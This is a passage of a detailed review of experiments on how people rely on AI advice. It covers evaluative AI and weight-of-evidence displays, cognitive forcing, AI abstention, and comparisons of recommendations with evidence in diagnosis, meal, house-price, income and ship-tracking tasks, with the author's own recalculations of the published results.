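Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show the starting odds separately from the evidence because people tend to neglect them. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, ten machine-learning practitioners used their tool on a model that sorted news articles into categories. Seven struggled with the starting probabilities, and most participants still ignored or misused them, but they could use the tool to answer questions in which those probabilities mattered. Some confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Doctors may find such numbers even harder,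 although a tool can replace them with labels, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour".

### What adding the weights assumes

Adding the weights is correct only if the features are independent, both among lesions that fit the hypothesis and among those that don't. Suppose a lesion has a crust exactly when it bleeds. The crust would also get a weight of +1.10, and adding it would raise the odds of basal cell carcinoma from 3:4 to 9:4 and the probability to 0.69. This increase would be a mistake, because the doctor could already infer the crust from the bleeding.

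The tool can avoid this problem by calculating each weight given the features already counted, which would give the crust a weight of zero. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' method allows for this, but it requires many more probabilities, and the weights can depend on the order in which the tool takes the features. The common shortcut, naive Bayes, treats features as independent within each class. Le and colleagues used it for house prices, even though a house's age and construction quality may well be related.

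With more than two hypotheses, adding the weights may not give the exact probability even if the features are independent within each diagnosis, because "not basal cell carcinoma" is a mixture of different diseases. In the example, 15% of melanomas might bleed and 90% change colour, against 25% and 30% of actinic keratoses. These figures average out to the 20% and 60% above. If the features are independent within each diagnosis, the exact probability of basal cell carcinoma is 0.46, while adding the weights gives 0.43. The error is small here, but the reliability of the weights on the screen still depends on the assumptions behind them.

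### Turning images into features

Features such as the age of a house are easy to list. Images are harder because the raw input is thousands of pixels, and a weight for each one would be useless to a doctor. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest grouping neighbouring pixels and giving each group a single weight. Visual Evaluative AI, the software behind EvaSkan, instead uses concepts, which are patterns in the image that a person can recognise.

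The software starts with a neural network that has learned to classify skin lesions. Just before its final step, one such network represents each image as 2,048 numbers that a doctor can't interpret. The software condenses these numbers into a few concepts and replaces the network's final step with one that calculates each concept's weight of evidence.

The tool has two versions. The labelled version uses twelve concepts with names such as "irregular streaks" and "blue-whitish veil". The main collection of images had no concept labels, so Le and colleagues trained the tool to detect each concept using 50 images that showed it and 50 that did not, all from a different collection. The unlabelled version finds recurring patterns without labelled examples and calls them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". It marks each pattern on the patient's image and shows five other images that contain it, and the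 doctor has to work out what they have in common. Experts don't have to label images for this version, and it may reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to name.

Using concepts changed accuracy little. Le and colleagues tested the models on 140 images, 20 for each diagnosis, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 100. The best of their three original networks scored 80.3. With the weight-of-evidence step, the unlabelled version scored 80.6 and the labelled version 79.5. A model can reach the right diagnosis while detecting streaks where a dermatologist would see none, or while giving a concept the wrong weight, so these scores don't establish that the evidence is accurate, though Le and colleagues take them as a sign that it is.

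### When evidence amounts to advice

Prudence asks what you are proposing before commenting, but Miller's interface puts three diagnoses in bold before the doctor has proposed anything. This in effect advises her not to spend time on the other four. If melanoma had fallen just below the cut-off, she could still have selected it, but she would have had less reason to. Miller suggests highlighting every option whose probability is close enough to that of the most likely one. When one diagnosis is much more probable than the others, that rule could leave only that diagnosis in bold, which would in effect be a recommendation.

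In Data/Frame theory, experts do this narrowing themselves, and a tool that does it for them takes over part of the judgement Miller wants to protect. Novices may need the help more than experts do. In other designs Miller lists, the tool could show nothing until the doctor has chosen an answer and then intervene only if there is strong disagreement, or the doctor could select the findings she thinks important and see which diagnoses they support.

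Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, define the task of evaluative AI as ranking the hypotheses, which brings it closer to making a recommendation. They propose a network in which symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. Each item and each link has a weight between 0 and 1, and a formula combines these weights into a final strength for each treatment. In their simplified example, antiviral therapy and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) at 0.31.

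Yin and colleagues claim that this structure improves on the weight of evidence because it can represent chains of reasoning and lets users challenge any part of it. A doctor who thinks a symptom counts for too much can lower its weight and see whether the ranking changes. They acknowledge that users might add misleading evidence and that their approach assumes a correctly built network.

They describe the ranking as the system's "preferences" rather than a final decision. But without the tie, one treatment would have ranked first, and a doctor in a hurry could take that as the answer. Miller warned in his 2023 paper that showing probabilities might make people fixate on the most likely option, and a ranking seems to carry the same risk.

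A tool can give its answer away even if it never ranks anything. With the invented figures above, a doctor who examined all three diagnoses would see these weights:

| Diagnosis | Bleeding | Recent colour change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | +1.10 | −0.69 | +0.41 |
| Melanoma | −1.04 | +1.10 | +0.06 |
| Actinic keratosis | −0.41 | −0.69 | −1.10 |

Le and colleagues point out that when all the hypotheses start out equally likely, a model can take the one with the highest total as its prediction. Here that is basal cell carcinoma, and if the totals were hidden, the doctor could still work out the prediction by adding up the numbers. The highest total is a less reliable guide to the model's prediction when the starting probabilities differ, because the model can choose a common diagnosis even if its total is lower.

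She doesn't have to accept the model's total, though. Le and colleagues suggest that people multiply each weight by how important they think the feature is. In their example, a clinician sees that dense hair in the image has a large weight but gives it an importance of zero because she knows hair is irrelevant. The table also shows her strong evidence both for and against melanoma, which a bare recommendation would hide. An answer she has to work out may also influence her less than one on the screen. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people were similarly accurate with recommendations and with hypothesis-driven support, but that only recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they required.

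Withholding the recommendation can't correct a model that is wrong. In the running example, the lesion is a melanoma, but the table favours basal cell carcinoma. This could happen even if every figure were accurate, since some melanomas bleed and look like something else. The model could also have learned the wrong frequencies, in which case the errors affect the evidence on both sides. Le and colleagues call it "deceptive evidence" when the evidence is strongest for a wrong option.

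The problem is worse when the weights come from a model whose workings are hidden. For such models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the model's predictions instead of the true diagnoses. The weights then describe what leads the model to predict melanoma, which may differ from what melanomas look like. Because they are derived from the model's predictions, they don't give a doctor an independent second opinion on its judgement.

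### The limits Miller accepts

Miller thinks evaluative AI suits medium- or high-stakes decisions that a person is accountable for and makes rarely enough to have time to explore the options. Diagnosing a possible skin cancer may qualify, but sorting hundreds of images a day at a clinic may not. He accepts that recommendations may be better for low-stakes, urgent or large-scale decisions.

He also asks why people who ignore recommendations and explanations would pay attention to evidence, and calls it a very real risk that they won't. He replies that evaluative AI gives them more control and follows the way they reason naturally. That is a prediction about how people will behave, and agreement with a theory of expert reasoning can't confirm it. The theory describes people who are already looking for evidence, so it doesn't show that people who aren't looking would pay attention to it.

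Examining several hypotheses also takes more effort than reading one answer. Filtering and good layout can reduce the work, but Miller doubts that the total mental load will be lower than with a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance but were the ones participants liked least, and Miller expects the same trade-off with evaluative AI. Although his audience preferred Prudence, he thinks people in experiments will probably choose less work and get worse results.

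His framework also doesn't help people decide how much each outcome matters. The evidence might persuade a doctor that melanoma is the less likely diagnosis, but she would still have to judge whether a one-in-three chance of it justifies a biopsy.

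## Experiments that delay or withhold the AI's answer

The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing designs against both ordinary explanations and no AI, so it measured how much harm wrong advice does and how much of that harm forcing prevents.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They looked at a photo of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

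The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the questions. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, each with an estimated carbohydrate saving and a flavour similarity score. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which had little. A participant who compared the list with the photo could have noticed that, say, the rice was missing.

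Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question of each was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12. In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs were the button, the first answer and the 30-second wait. The researchers recruited 260 people and analysed data from 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate.

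| Share of right answers | Ordinary explanations | Forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Both choices, all questions | 35% | 33% | 17% |
| Both choices, AI wrong | 3% | 9% | 18% |

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, 64% of answers agreed with it under ordinary explanations and 48% under forcing. Without the AI, 49% of answers to these questions were right. Wrong advice with ordinary explanations lowered that to 8%, and forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, so people would still have done better without the AI. For the two choices together, forcing also produced more right answers, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance, which was 30% with ordinary explanations and 26% with forcing.

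Contrary to the researchers' prediction, cognitive forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy, and both groups scored well below the AI's 75%.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another either. If the anchoring account is right, answering first should have beaten the wait, unless people used the 30 seconds to form a view. The researchers expected people to do this, but none of their measures shows whether they did. On the questions the AI got wrong, the people who answered first presumably began about as accurate as those without AI, with roughly half their answers right. Unless they finished far ahead of the other two forcing groups, many of them must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. That would be evidence against the idea that people stick to answers they have written down.

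### What forcing costs when the AI is right

Forcing helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes but left their overall accuracy about the same, so they may also have rejected more of its good advice. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of how much. The AI was right on three questions out of four, so

accuracy over all questions = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong

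For the ingredient to remove, accuracy when the AI was right comes to (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75, or about 72%, with ordinary explanations. With forcing it is (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75, or about 67%. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If a is the AI's accuracy,

net effect of forcing = (1 − a) × gain − a × loss

and this is zero when

a = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 0.19 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.79

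With an AI that is right 75% of the time, forcing makes people one point more accurate, as it did in the experiment. If the AI were right 60% of the time, the gain would be nearly 5 points. But with an AI that is right 90% of the time, forcing would make people 2.6 points less accurate, and at 95% the loss would be 3.8 points.

Rounding in the published percentages means the true value behind the 0.79 figure could be between about 0.75 and 0.84, and chance differences between participants widen that range further. The five-point loss depends on overall accuracies that did not differ significantly, so the real loss could be larger or zero.

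The calculation also assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as the AI improves, but they may not. People might check a very accurate AI less, so forcing would have more over-reliance to correct. Or the AI's few mistakes might be too subtle for people to catch, no matter how long they think.

The general pattern is more certain than the number. If forcing makes people at all less accurate when the AI is right, then above some level of AI accuracy it will make them less accurate overall, even while it reduces over-reliance. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would wrongly conclude that forcing had helped.

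Forcing could still be worthwhile with a very accurate AI if the mistakes it prevents are more serious than the ones it causes. If an error people make when the AI is wrong does five times as much harm as one they make when it is right, the break-even accuracy is (5 × 0.19) ÷ (5 × 0.19 + 0.05), or 95%.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Its benefit then depends on how accurate the AI is in those cases. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time when it reports low confidence, and the figures above suggest that forcing would help there. This approach requires the model to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If the model labeled the melanoma a basal cell carcinoma with high confidence, the forcing function would not be triggered.

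### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues' group averages only partly support the claim in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.91 with ordinary explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and their wish to use the system often at 3.78 and 3.62, but neither difference is significant. They found the task about equally difficult in both cases. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, at an average of 2.95 against 2.64, but they liked having no AI least.

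The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations between people's ratings and their performance. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. People who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. These patterns might arise because forcing is unpleasant, or because sceptical people catch more mistakes under any design. If the second explanation is correct, making a design less pleasant would achieve nothing.

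The researchers also measured Need for Cognition with four questions and split participants at the median. The higher-scoring half did better overall, finding the right ingredient 67% of the time against 44% for the lower half. Contrary to the habit account, though, they were no better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw ordinary explanations without forcing. They found the right ingredient on 8% of the questions the AI got wrong, and the lower half did so on 9%. The higher half gave the AI's wrong answer more often, 77% of the time against 50%, because the lower half more often chose a different wrong answer.

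Forcing raised those success rates to 29% and 26%, a similar gain for both halves. The case that it favours people who enjoy thinking rests on the harder test of getting both choices right. On that test, the higher half improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the lower half's rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant. Over-reliance on the first choice fell significantly in the higher half, from 77% to 57%, but the lower half's fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. It might, but they tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the halves differ.

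Participants in the upper half for Need for Cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, trusted the system less with forcing than with ordinary explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and wanted to use it less (3.44 against 3.75). The lower half's ratings did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people low in Need for Cognition might therefore accept stricter forcing and benefit from it, though they didn't test this.

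### What becomes of the first answer

Buçinca and colleagues based their answer-first and waiting designs partly on two earlier studies. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) studied people who used statistical risk assessments, such as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Buçinca and colleagues cite this experiment in favour of the human-first order, but it provides little evidence about over-reliance, because a risk assessment gives a probability, which isn't proved wrong when a defendant with a 30% risk fails to appear.

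Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, asked whether people benefit from waiting for an algorithm's output. They suggested that a fast response suits a word processor but may be less appropriate when deciding whether to consider someone for parole. As their title states, people judged the algorithm's accuracy better when it was slow. Buçinca and colleagues cite this as evidence that delay makes users more accurate, but the two outcomes are different, because someone can learn that an algorithm is right three times out of four without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

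A more direct way to study the human-first order is to follow people's first answers and see which ones they change. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, recorded this for 108 people who each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. For every question, they answered alone, answered again after seeing the AI's suggestion without reasons, and answered a third time with one of six aids. The AI was right 77.5% of the time. The counts that Chen and colleagues give for answers before and after the suggestion, pooled across all six groups, work out as follows:

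| | AI wrong (486 answers) | AI right (1,674 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the suggestion | 42% | 71% |
| Right afterwards | 26% | 80% |
| Right first answers that became wrong | 46% | 5% |
| Wrong first answers that became right | 7% | 42% |

Answering first did not protect people from bad advice. They ended up wrong 46% of the time when the AI contradicted a right answer, and right 42% of the time when it contradicted a wrong one. They followed the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so as a group they showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy still rose slightly, from 65% to 68%, because the AI was right much more often than wrong.

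Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show whether seeing the AI's answer first would have misled more people, though the meal experiment suggests it would. But in both experiments, people still over-relied on the AI a good deal after thinking about the question themselves, which is hard to explain by inattention alone. Some may have had little confidence in their answers. Participants' own answers were also less often right on the questions the AI got wrong, so those questions were probably harder.

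The six aids were a written explanation, a visual explanation, a display of confidence levels, a request for the person's own confidence, questions generated by the AI, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far. Chen and colleagues class the last four as forcing functions. They use the term more loosely than Buçinca and colleagues, who put a display of the AI's confidence, which doesn't interrupt anyone, among their ordinary designs.

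It is unclear which of these aids worked, because Chen and colleagues' abstract and results match only on confidence levels. In the abstract, they report that confidence levels, written explanations and the performance chart made people significantly more accurate. In the results, only confidence levels and visual explanations did so, while the chart falls short of significance and written explanations have no clear effect. Asking people for their own confidence increased the researchers' measure of engagement but not accuracy, and the AI's questions improved neither significantly. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

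### Answering first can increase use of the AI

The loss calculated from the meal experiment assumes that forcing makes people follow good advice less often. But people who try a problem first may also discover that they need help. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found some evidence of this in an experiment with 130 people and two well-known puzzles. One was the bat-and-ball problem. In its usual form, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind quickly, but the answer is five. The other was the Monty Hall problem, which is about whether to change your choice of door in a game show.

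Participants chose from five answers to each puzzle. One group had no help. A second could click on any of three ready-made questions to ChatGPT and read its replies. The researchers had prepared these replies in advance, and they were always correct. A third group had the same help but saw the puzzle without it first. They could skip this step, but almost nobody did.

People with no help got 33% of the answers right, and those who had ChatGPT from the start got 49%. Those who had to answer first got 38% right on their first attempt and 67% once they could consult ChatGPT. The difference between 49% and 67% is significant, though it comes from two puzzles and about 40 people in each group.

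The answer-first group also consulted ChatGPT more, on an average of 1.33 questions per person, compared with 0.63 in the group that had it from the start. The 41 people in that group consulted it 26 times in total, so at least 15 of them never used it. The main problem with immediate access in this experiment was under-reliance, and answering first seems to have reduced it.

Hussein Keke and colleagues think people noticed a conflict between their own answer and the AI's, which made them reason more carefully. But people could notice a conflict only after asking for ChatGPT's help, so this can't fully explain why they asked more often. They may have become less sure of themselves after struggling with the puzzle, or just been curious to check. They also saw each puzzle twice, which gave them more time to work it out. An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding a group that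 answers twice without AI.

Asking ChatGPT more often could only help because it was never wrong, but the same increase could do harm with a less reliable chatbot. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which people were right about 46% of the time alone, 71% when a chatbot gave the right answer and about 31% when it gave a wrong one. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong. People high in Need for Cognition rejected wrong answers more often, an advantage that Buçinca and colleagues didn't find among people who saw ordinary explanations.

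### Holding back part of the explanation

Designers can also show the AI's answer immediately but leave out some of the reasons, hoping that people will think harder to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

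Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Any extra care people took because part of the explanation was missing did not make up for the information they lost. The result fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when checking takes less effort. Checking is harder with a partial explanation than with a full one, while accepting the suggestion is just as easy.

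People could check these explanations themselves, as with the mazes, so full explanations may have less of an advantage in tasks such as diagnosis, where people often can't. The comparison also covered only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people with partial explanations rejected more of the right ones. As in the meal experiment, people high in Need for Cognition benefited more, but here the benefit came from the explanations themselves.

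### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Forcing functions add to the work of using an AI, while an AI that abstains, or stays silent on some cases, gives people less advice to evaluate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 online participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones.

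All participants answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. One group got advice on every question. The other group got no advice on two of the four questions from question three to question six. The researchers had told this group that the AI would speak when it judged that its input would help, but they chose the two questions at random. On the last two questions, both groups got advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

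The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the quarter or so who rated their financial skill highest, 38.2% switched when the AI had always given advice and 53.3% when it had sometimes been silent. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the fall among the less confident was not. The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they responded to the silences.

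Withholding advice on some questions seems to have prevented a decline in people's use of it. Wolczynski and colleagues looked separately at questions that self-rated experts had first answered wrongly. Those who always got advice switched answers on 57% of these questions early on and 41% later, while those who sometimes got none went from 61% to 67%. In an exploratory analysis, withholding advice also improved final accuracy more for self-rated experts than for other people.

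The researchers attribute this to mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), while other people reported the same amount either way. But the researchers estimate that lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. They also measured effort after all the decisions, so people who had found the advice helpful may have remembered the task as easier. Where the AI was silent for one group, it recommended the other good option to some people in the comparison group who had already picked a good one. Confident people may have learned to ignore this correct but pointless advice, which would also contribute to the difference.

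The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so every extra switch was harmless or helpful. In practice, a developer would want the AI to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong, which would change the case for forcing on the questions it does answer. Suppose an AI is wrong on 25 cases out of 100 and stays silent on 20, including 12 of the 25. It then gives advice on 80 cases and is right on 67 of them, or 84%. On the rough figures from the meal experiment, forcing people to think before they see the advice of an AI that accurate would no longer improve their overall accuracy.

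## Experiments that replace the recommendation with evidence

In their house-price experiment, Le and colleagues removed the recommendation, whereas cognitive forcing keeps it and changes how people come to it. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first controlled comparison of Miller's approach with more familiar designs. The 302 participants, from Britain, the United States and Australia, signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

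Each participant judged 12 houses. The screen showed six facts about a house, such as its age, location and construction quality, and participants divided 100 points among low, medium and high price bands. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it, a second saw the same weights without knowing which band they referred to, and a third saw the weights for all three bands. Le and colleagues picked the houses so that the model would be wrong about six of them, and didn't tell participants.

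| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Right answers (calculated) | 54% | 52% | 61% |

The last row, the overall error rate, isn't in the paper. It is the average of the two rows above, because the printed formula for over-reliance counts every wrong answer people gave when the model was wrong, and there were six houses of each kind.

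People who saw evidence for every band had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, and they took no longer. Their over-reliance was 21 points lower than in the group that saw the prediction, while their under-reliance was 7 points higher. Showing people the evidence for the model's prediction but hiding the prediction itself cut over-reliance by almost as much, but it more than doubled under-reliance and did not improve accuracy. Hiding the prediction made people disagree with the model more often, but they needed evidence about the other bands to judge better when to disagree.

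None of the three groups did well, though, as their average Brier scores were all worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Someone who ignored the model's output and guessed at random would be wrong about two houses in three, and so would score 67% on over-reliance. Le and colleagues had no group without AI to show how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

### What people did with the evidence

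Le and colleagues then showed the same houses to 95 new participants and asked them to explain each choice in writing. They ran this as a separate study because having to explain an answer itself makes people think, which could have changed the results of the first study. They kept 1,031 of the explanations and noted whether each one drew on the model's evidence or only on the facts about the house.

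For 10 of the 12 houses, people who could see evidence for all three bands mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it and judged the house by its features, apparently because they couldn't tell what the evidence was about. Those who saw the prediction used the facts to check it. One of them rejected a prediction because it didn't seem to account for the house's age.

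Showing evidence for every band also let people notice when the model's evidence did not clearly favour one band. For one house, low and medium had similar amounts of evidence for and against them, which a single predicted band would have hidden. A participant torn between the two chose medium because the age of the house counted heavily against low.

The opposite problem is "deceptive evidence", which all points to the wrong answer. For one house, all the evidence about the medium band was positive, and there was strong evidence against the high band. The right answer was high, but every participant who had this evidence chose medium, even though they had to write an explanation. People can notice a model's uncertainty only if its evidence is mixed, so when all the evidence points to the wrong answer, they have less reason to doubt that answer than if the model had given only a label.

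### An independent test on incomes

Miller co-wrote the house-price paper. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested his proposal independently and got a much less encouraging result. The 375 participants, all from Germany, each read 20 facts about four people, including age, education, working hours and life satisfaction. They estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income.

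Kornowicz used a simple statistical model that gave its own probability. For the evidence, he used SHAP, which divides a model's prediction into contributions from each fact. He showed the contributions as bar charts, with the evidence for a high income on one side and the evidence against on the other. He added written descriptions because people in a pretest had struggled with charts alone. In the evaluative AI group, participants saw none of this until they pressed one button for the evidence in favour or another for the evidence against.

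| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation alone | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on the screen from the start | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz had predicted that the evaluative AI group would make the best estimates. That group's estimates were the worst on average, although the differences among the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154 after a correction for multiple tests).

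That result doesn't establish that the designs are equally good. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, which is not in the paper, puts the gap between a recommendation alone and evaluative AI at 0.02 to 0.09 in favour of the recommendation. That calculation compares the best and worst of five groups, chosen after the results were known, which exaggerates the difference. Scores also varied most in the evaluative AI group, so a few very poor (high) scores may have raised its average, and the test that Kornowicz used gives extreme scores little weight. Each participant judged only four cases, so a single bad answer, such as giving a 90% chance of a high income to someone who had a low one, could add 0.20 to the participant's score.

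Missed evidence doesn't explain the poor average of the people who had the buttons either. Of those 91 people, 57 (63%) opened both sides of the evidence every time. Even if the other 34 missed some of it, the group's average should fall between the 0.185 scored by people who had the evidence from the start and the 0.200 scored by people with no AI at all. The actual average of 0.230 was worse than both, which is either partly chance or a sign that having to ask for evidence put people off in a way that Kornowicz didn't measure.

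Most people who opened both sides did so within a few seconds, which looks more like opening all the hidden panels before starting to read than testing a hypothesis. Kornowicz also asked participants how they had reached their estimates. Without AI, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the person, compared with 55% in the evaluative AI group. He suggests that people with AI had left some of the thinking to it. They may also have had more to write about, since half of the evaluative AI group mentioned the AI.

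Le and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their participants' explanations, which relied more on the model's evidence than on what people knew about houses. The researchers counted this as a success because people were using the model, but whether it is one depends on how good the evidence is.

### Why the two tests disagree

The two studies disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Kornowicz's closest comparison to the house-price experiment is between people who had a recommendation with evidence and people who had only the evidence, on the screen from the start. The evidence-only group did slightly better, by 0.016, and the corresponding gap in the house-price experiment was 0.023 in the same direction. The two Brier scores measure slightly different things, because Le and colleagues scored people's confidence in the band they chose and Kornowicz scored the probability of a high income.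 Kornowicz's groups were also too small to distinguish a gap of that size from zero.

Le and colleagues' participants always had some evidence on the screen, whereas Kornowicz hid it by default, both to give participants the freedom Miller wants for them and because he worried that showing it might anchor them. Freedom to choose what to examine is central to Miller's proposal, but these results suggest it may be the part that helps least, at least for people earning a few pounds from an online task.

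How often the model was right probably matters more. The model in the income study was right for 15 of the 20 people in the sample (75%), whereas Le and colleagues made sure theirs was wrong half the time. Their results favour evidence because disagreeing with a model that is wrong that often is a good policy. According to the break-even calculation used for the meal experiment, evidence would lose its advantage for all three bands if the model were right about 76% of the time. If the gains and losses carried over to the income task, which is a large assumption, Kornowicz should have found almost no difference between recommendations and evidence.

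The number of options could matter too. When there are only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so a person who has read the case for a high income has already read the case against a low one. The house-price task had three price bands, so evidence for one left the other two unexamined, and the people who could compare all three did best. But the tasks also differed in how much there was to read, with only six facts about a house and 20 about a person.

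Pay also differed, but in a way that makes the disagreement harder to explain. Le and colleagues paid £4, plus a £2 bonus for getting at least nine of the 12 houses right. Kornowicz paid £3, plus a bonus of up to £6 that rose as a participant's Brier score improved. He gave participants only four cases because Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions. They therefore had more to gain from each case. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay made people check the AI's answers more carefully. If higher pay also makes people check evidence more carefully, Kornowicz's bonus should have helped evaluative AI.

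Neither study required anyone to commit to a hypothesis first. In the income study, a participant could press both buttons before forming any view. Both studies are fair tests of what Miller proposed, but they can't show how evidence affects someone who has already written down a diagnosis and must then see the case against it. Kornowicz could easily have tested this by asking for an estimate before the buttons appeared.

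### Ships and their destinations

Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, applied the idea to a different kind of problem, working out what someone intends to do from what they have done so far. The 275 participants looked at pictures of a ship's track and judged which of three ports it was heading for. They also decided whether to send the Coast Guard, because the ship might be fishing illegally. It might, for instance, have entered a prohibited area, avoided a surveilled zone or switched off its signal.

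For each destination, the tool showed only the observation that supported it most and the one that weakened it most. Alshehri and colleagues give the example of a car that might be going to a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. Turning right counts against the park, and driving past the turn-off counts against the petrol station. Nothing counts against the supermarket, so the evidence reveals the AI's prediction, a risk that Alshehri and colleagues acknowledge.

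They compared this design with two kinds of recommendation, each with an explanation. One gave the AI's probabilities for all the possible goals, and the other gave only the goal with the highest probability. As in the house-price study, the AI was wrong half the time. Each participant judged six scenarios, two simple and four more complex, and made two decisions about each, which allows 12 comparisons between any two designs.

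People had significantly better Brier scores with evidence than with recommendations that included probabilities in three comparisons, and worse scores in none. Compared with recommendations without probabilities, evidence led to better scores in four comparisons and worse scores in five. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that evidence helps in complex scenarios. That fits the results when people judged which port the ship was heading for, where evidence led to better scores than recommendations without probabilities in three of the four complex scenarios and worse scores in both simple ones. But it doesn't fit the results for the Coast Guard decision, where evidence led to better scores than both kinds of recommendation in one simple scenario and worse scores than recommendations without probabilities in two complex ones.

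Reliance followed the familiar pattern on the first decision. People who saw only evidence agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong about the port, but they also made more mistakes when it was right. On the second decision, neither rate clearly differed.

Participants given probabilities also took about 15% longer than those given evidence. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the evidence group may have been faster because they skipped some options and used the evidence to confirm what they already thought. Miller hoped that evidence against a hypothesis would prevent this. The evidence group also found the tool less predictable than either kind of recommendation, and rated its explanations as less satisfying and less detailed than those that came with a bare recommendation.

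These experiments showed little sign that weighing evidence takes extra effort, although Miller expected people to dislike that effort and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) makes a similar point. Participants in the house-price study took equally long with each design. Kornowicz's groups reported about the same mental workload, although people with evidence spent 10 to 16 seconds longer on each case than people with only a recommendation.

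### How much evidence people ask for

Two designs can produce the same number of errors but different kinds. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Michaela Benk and Tim Miller gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a given theme. The sets included misleading words, so people could see a theme that wasn't there or miss one that was. They judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without it.

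The experiment had five groups. One had no AI, one got only a recommendation, and one got a recommendation with an explanation. The fourth got a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

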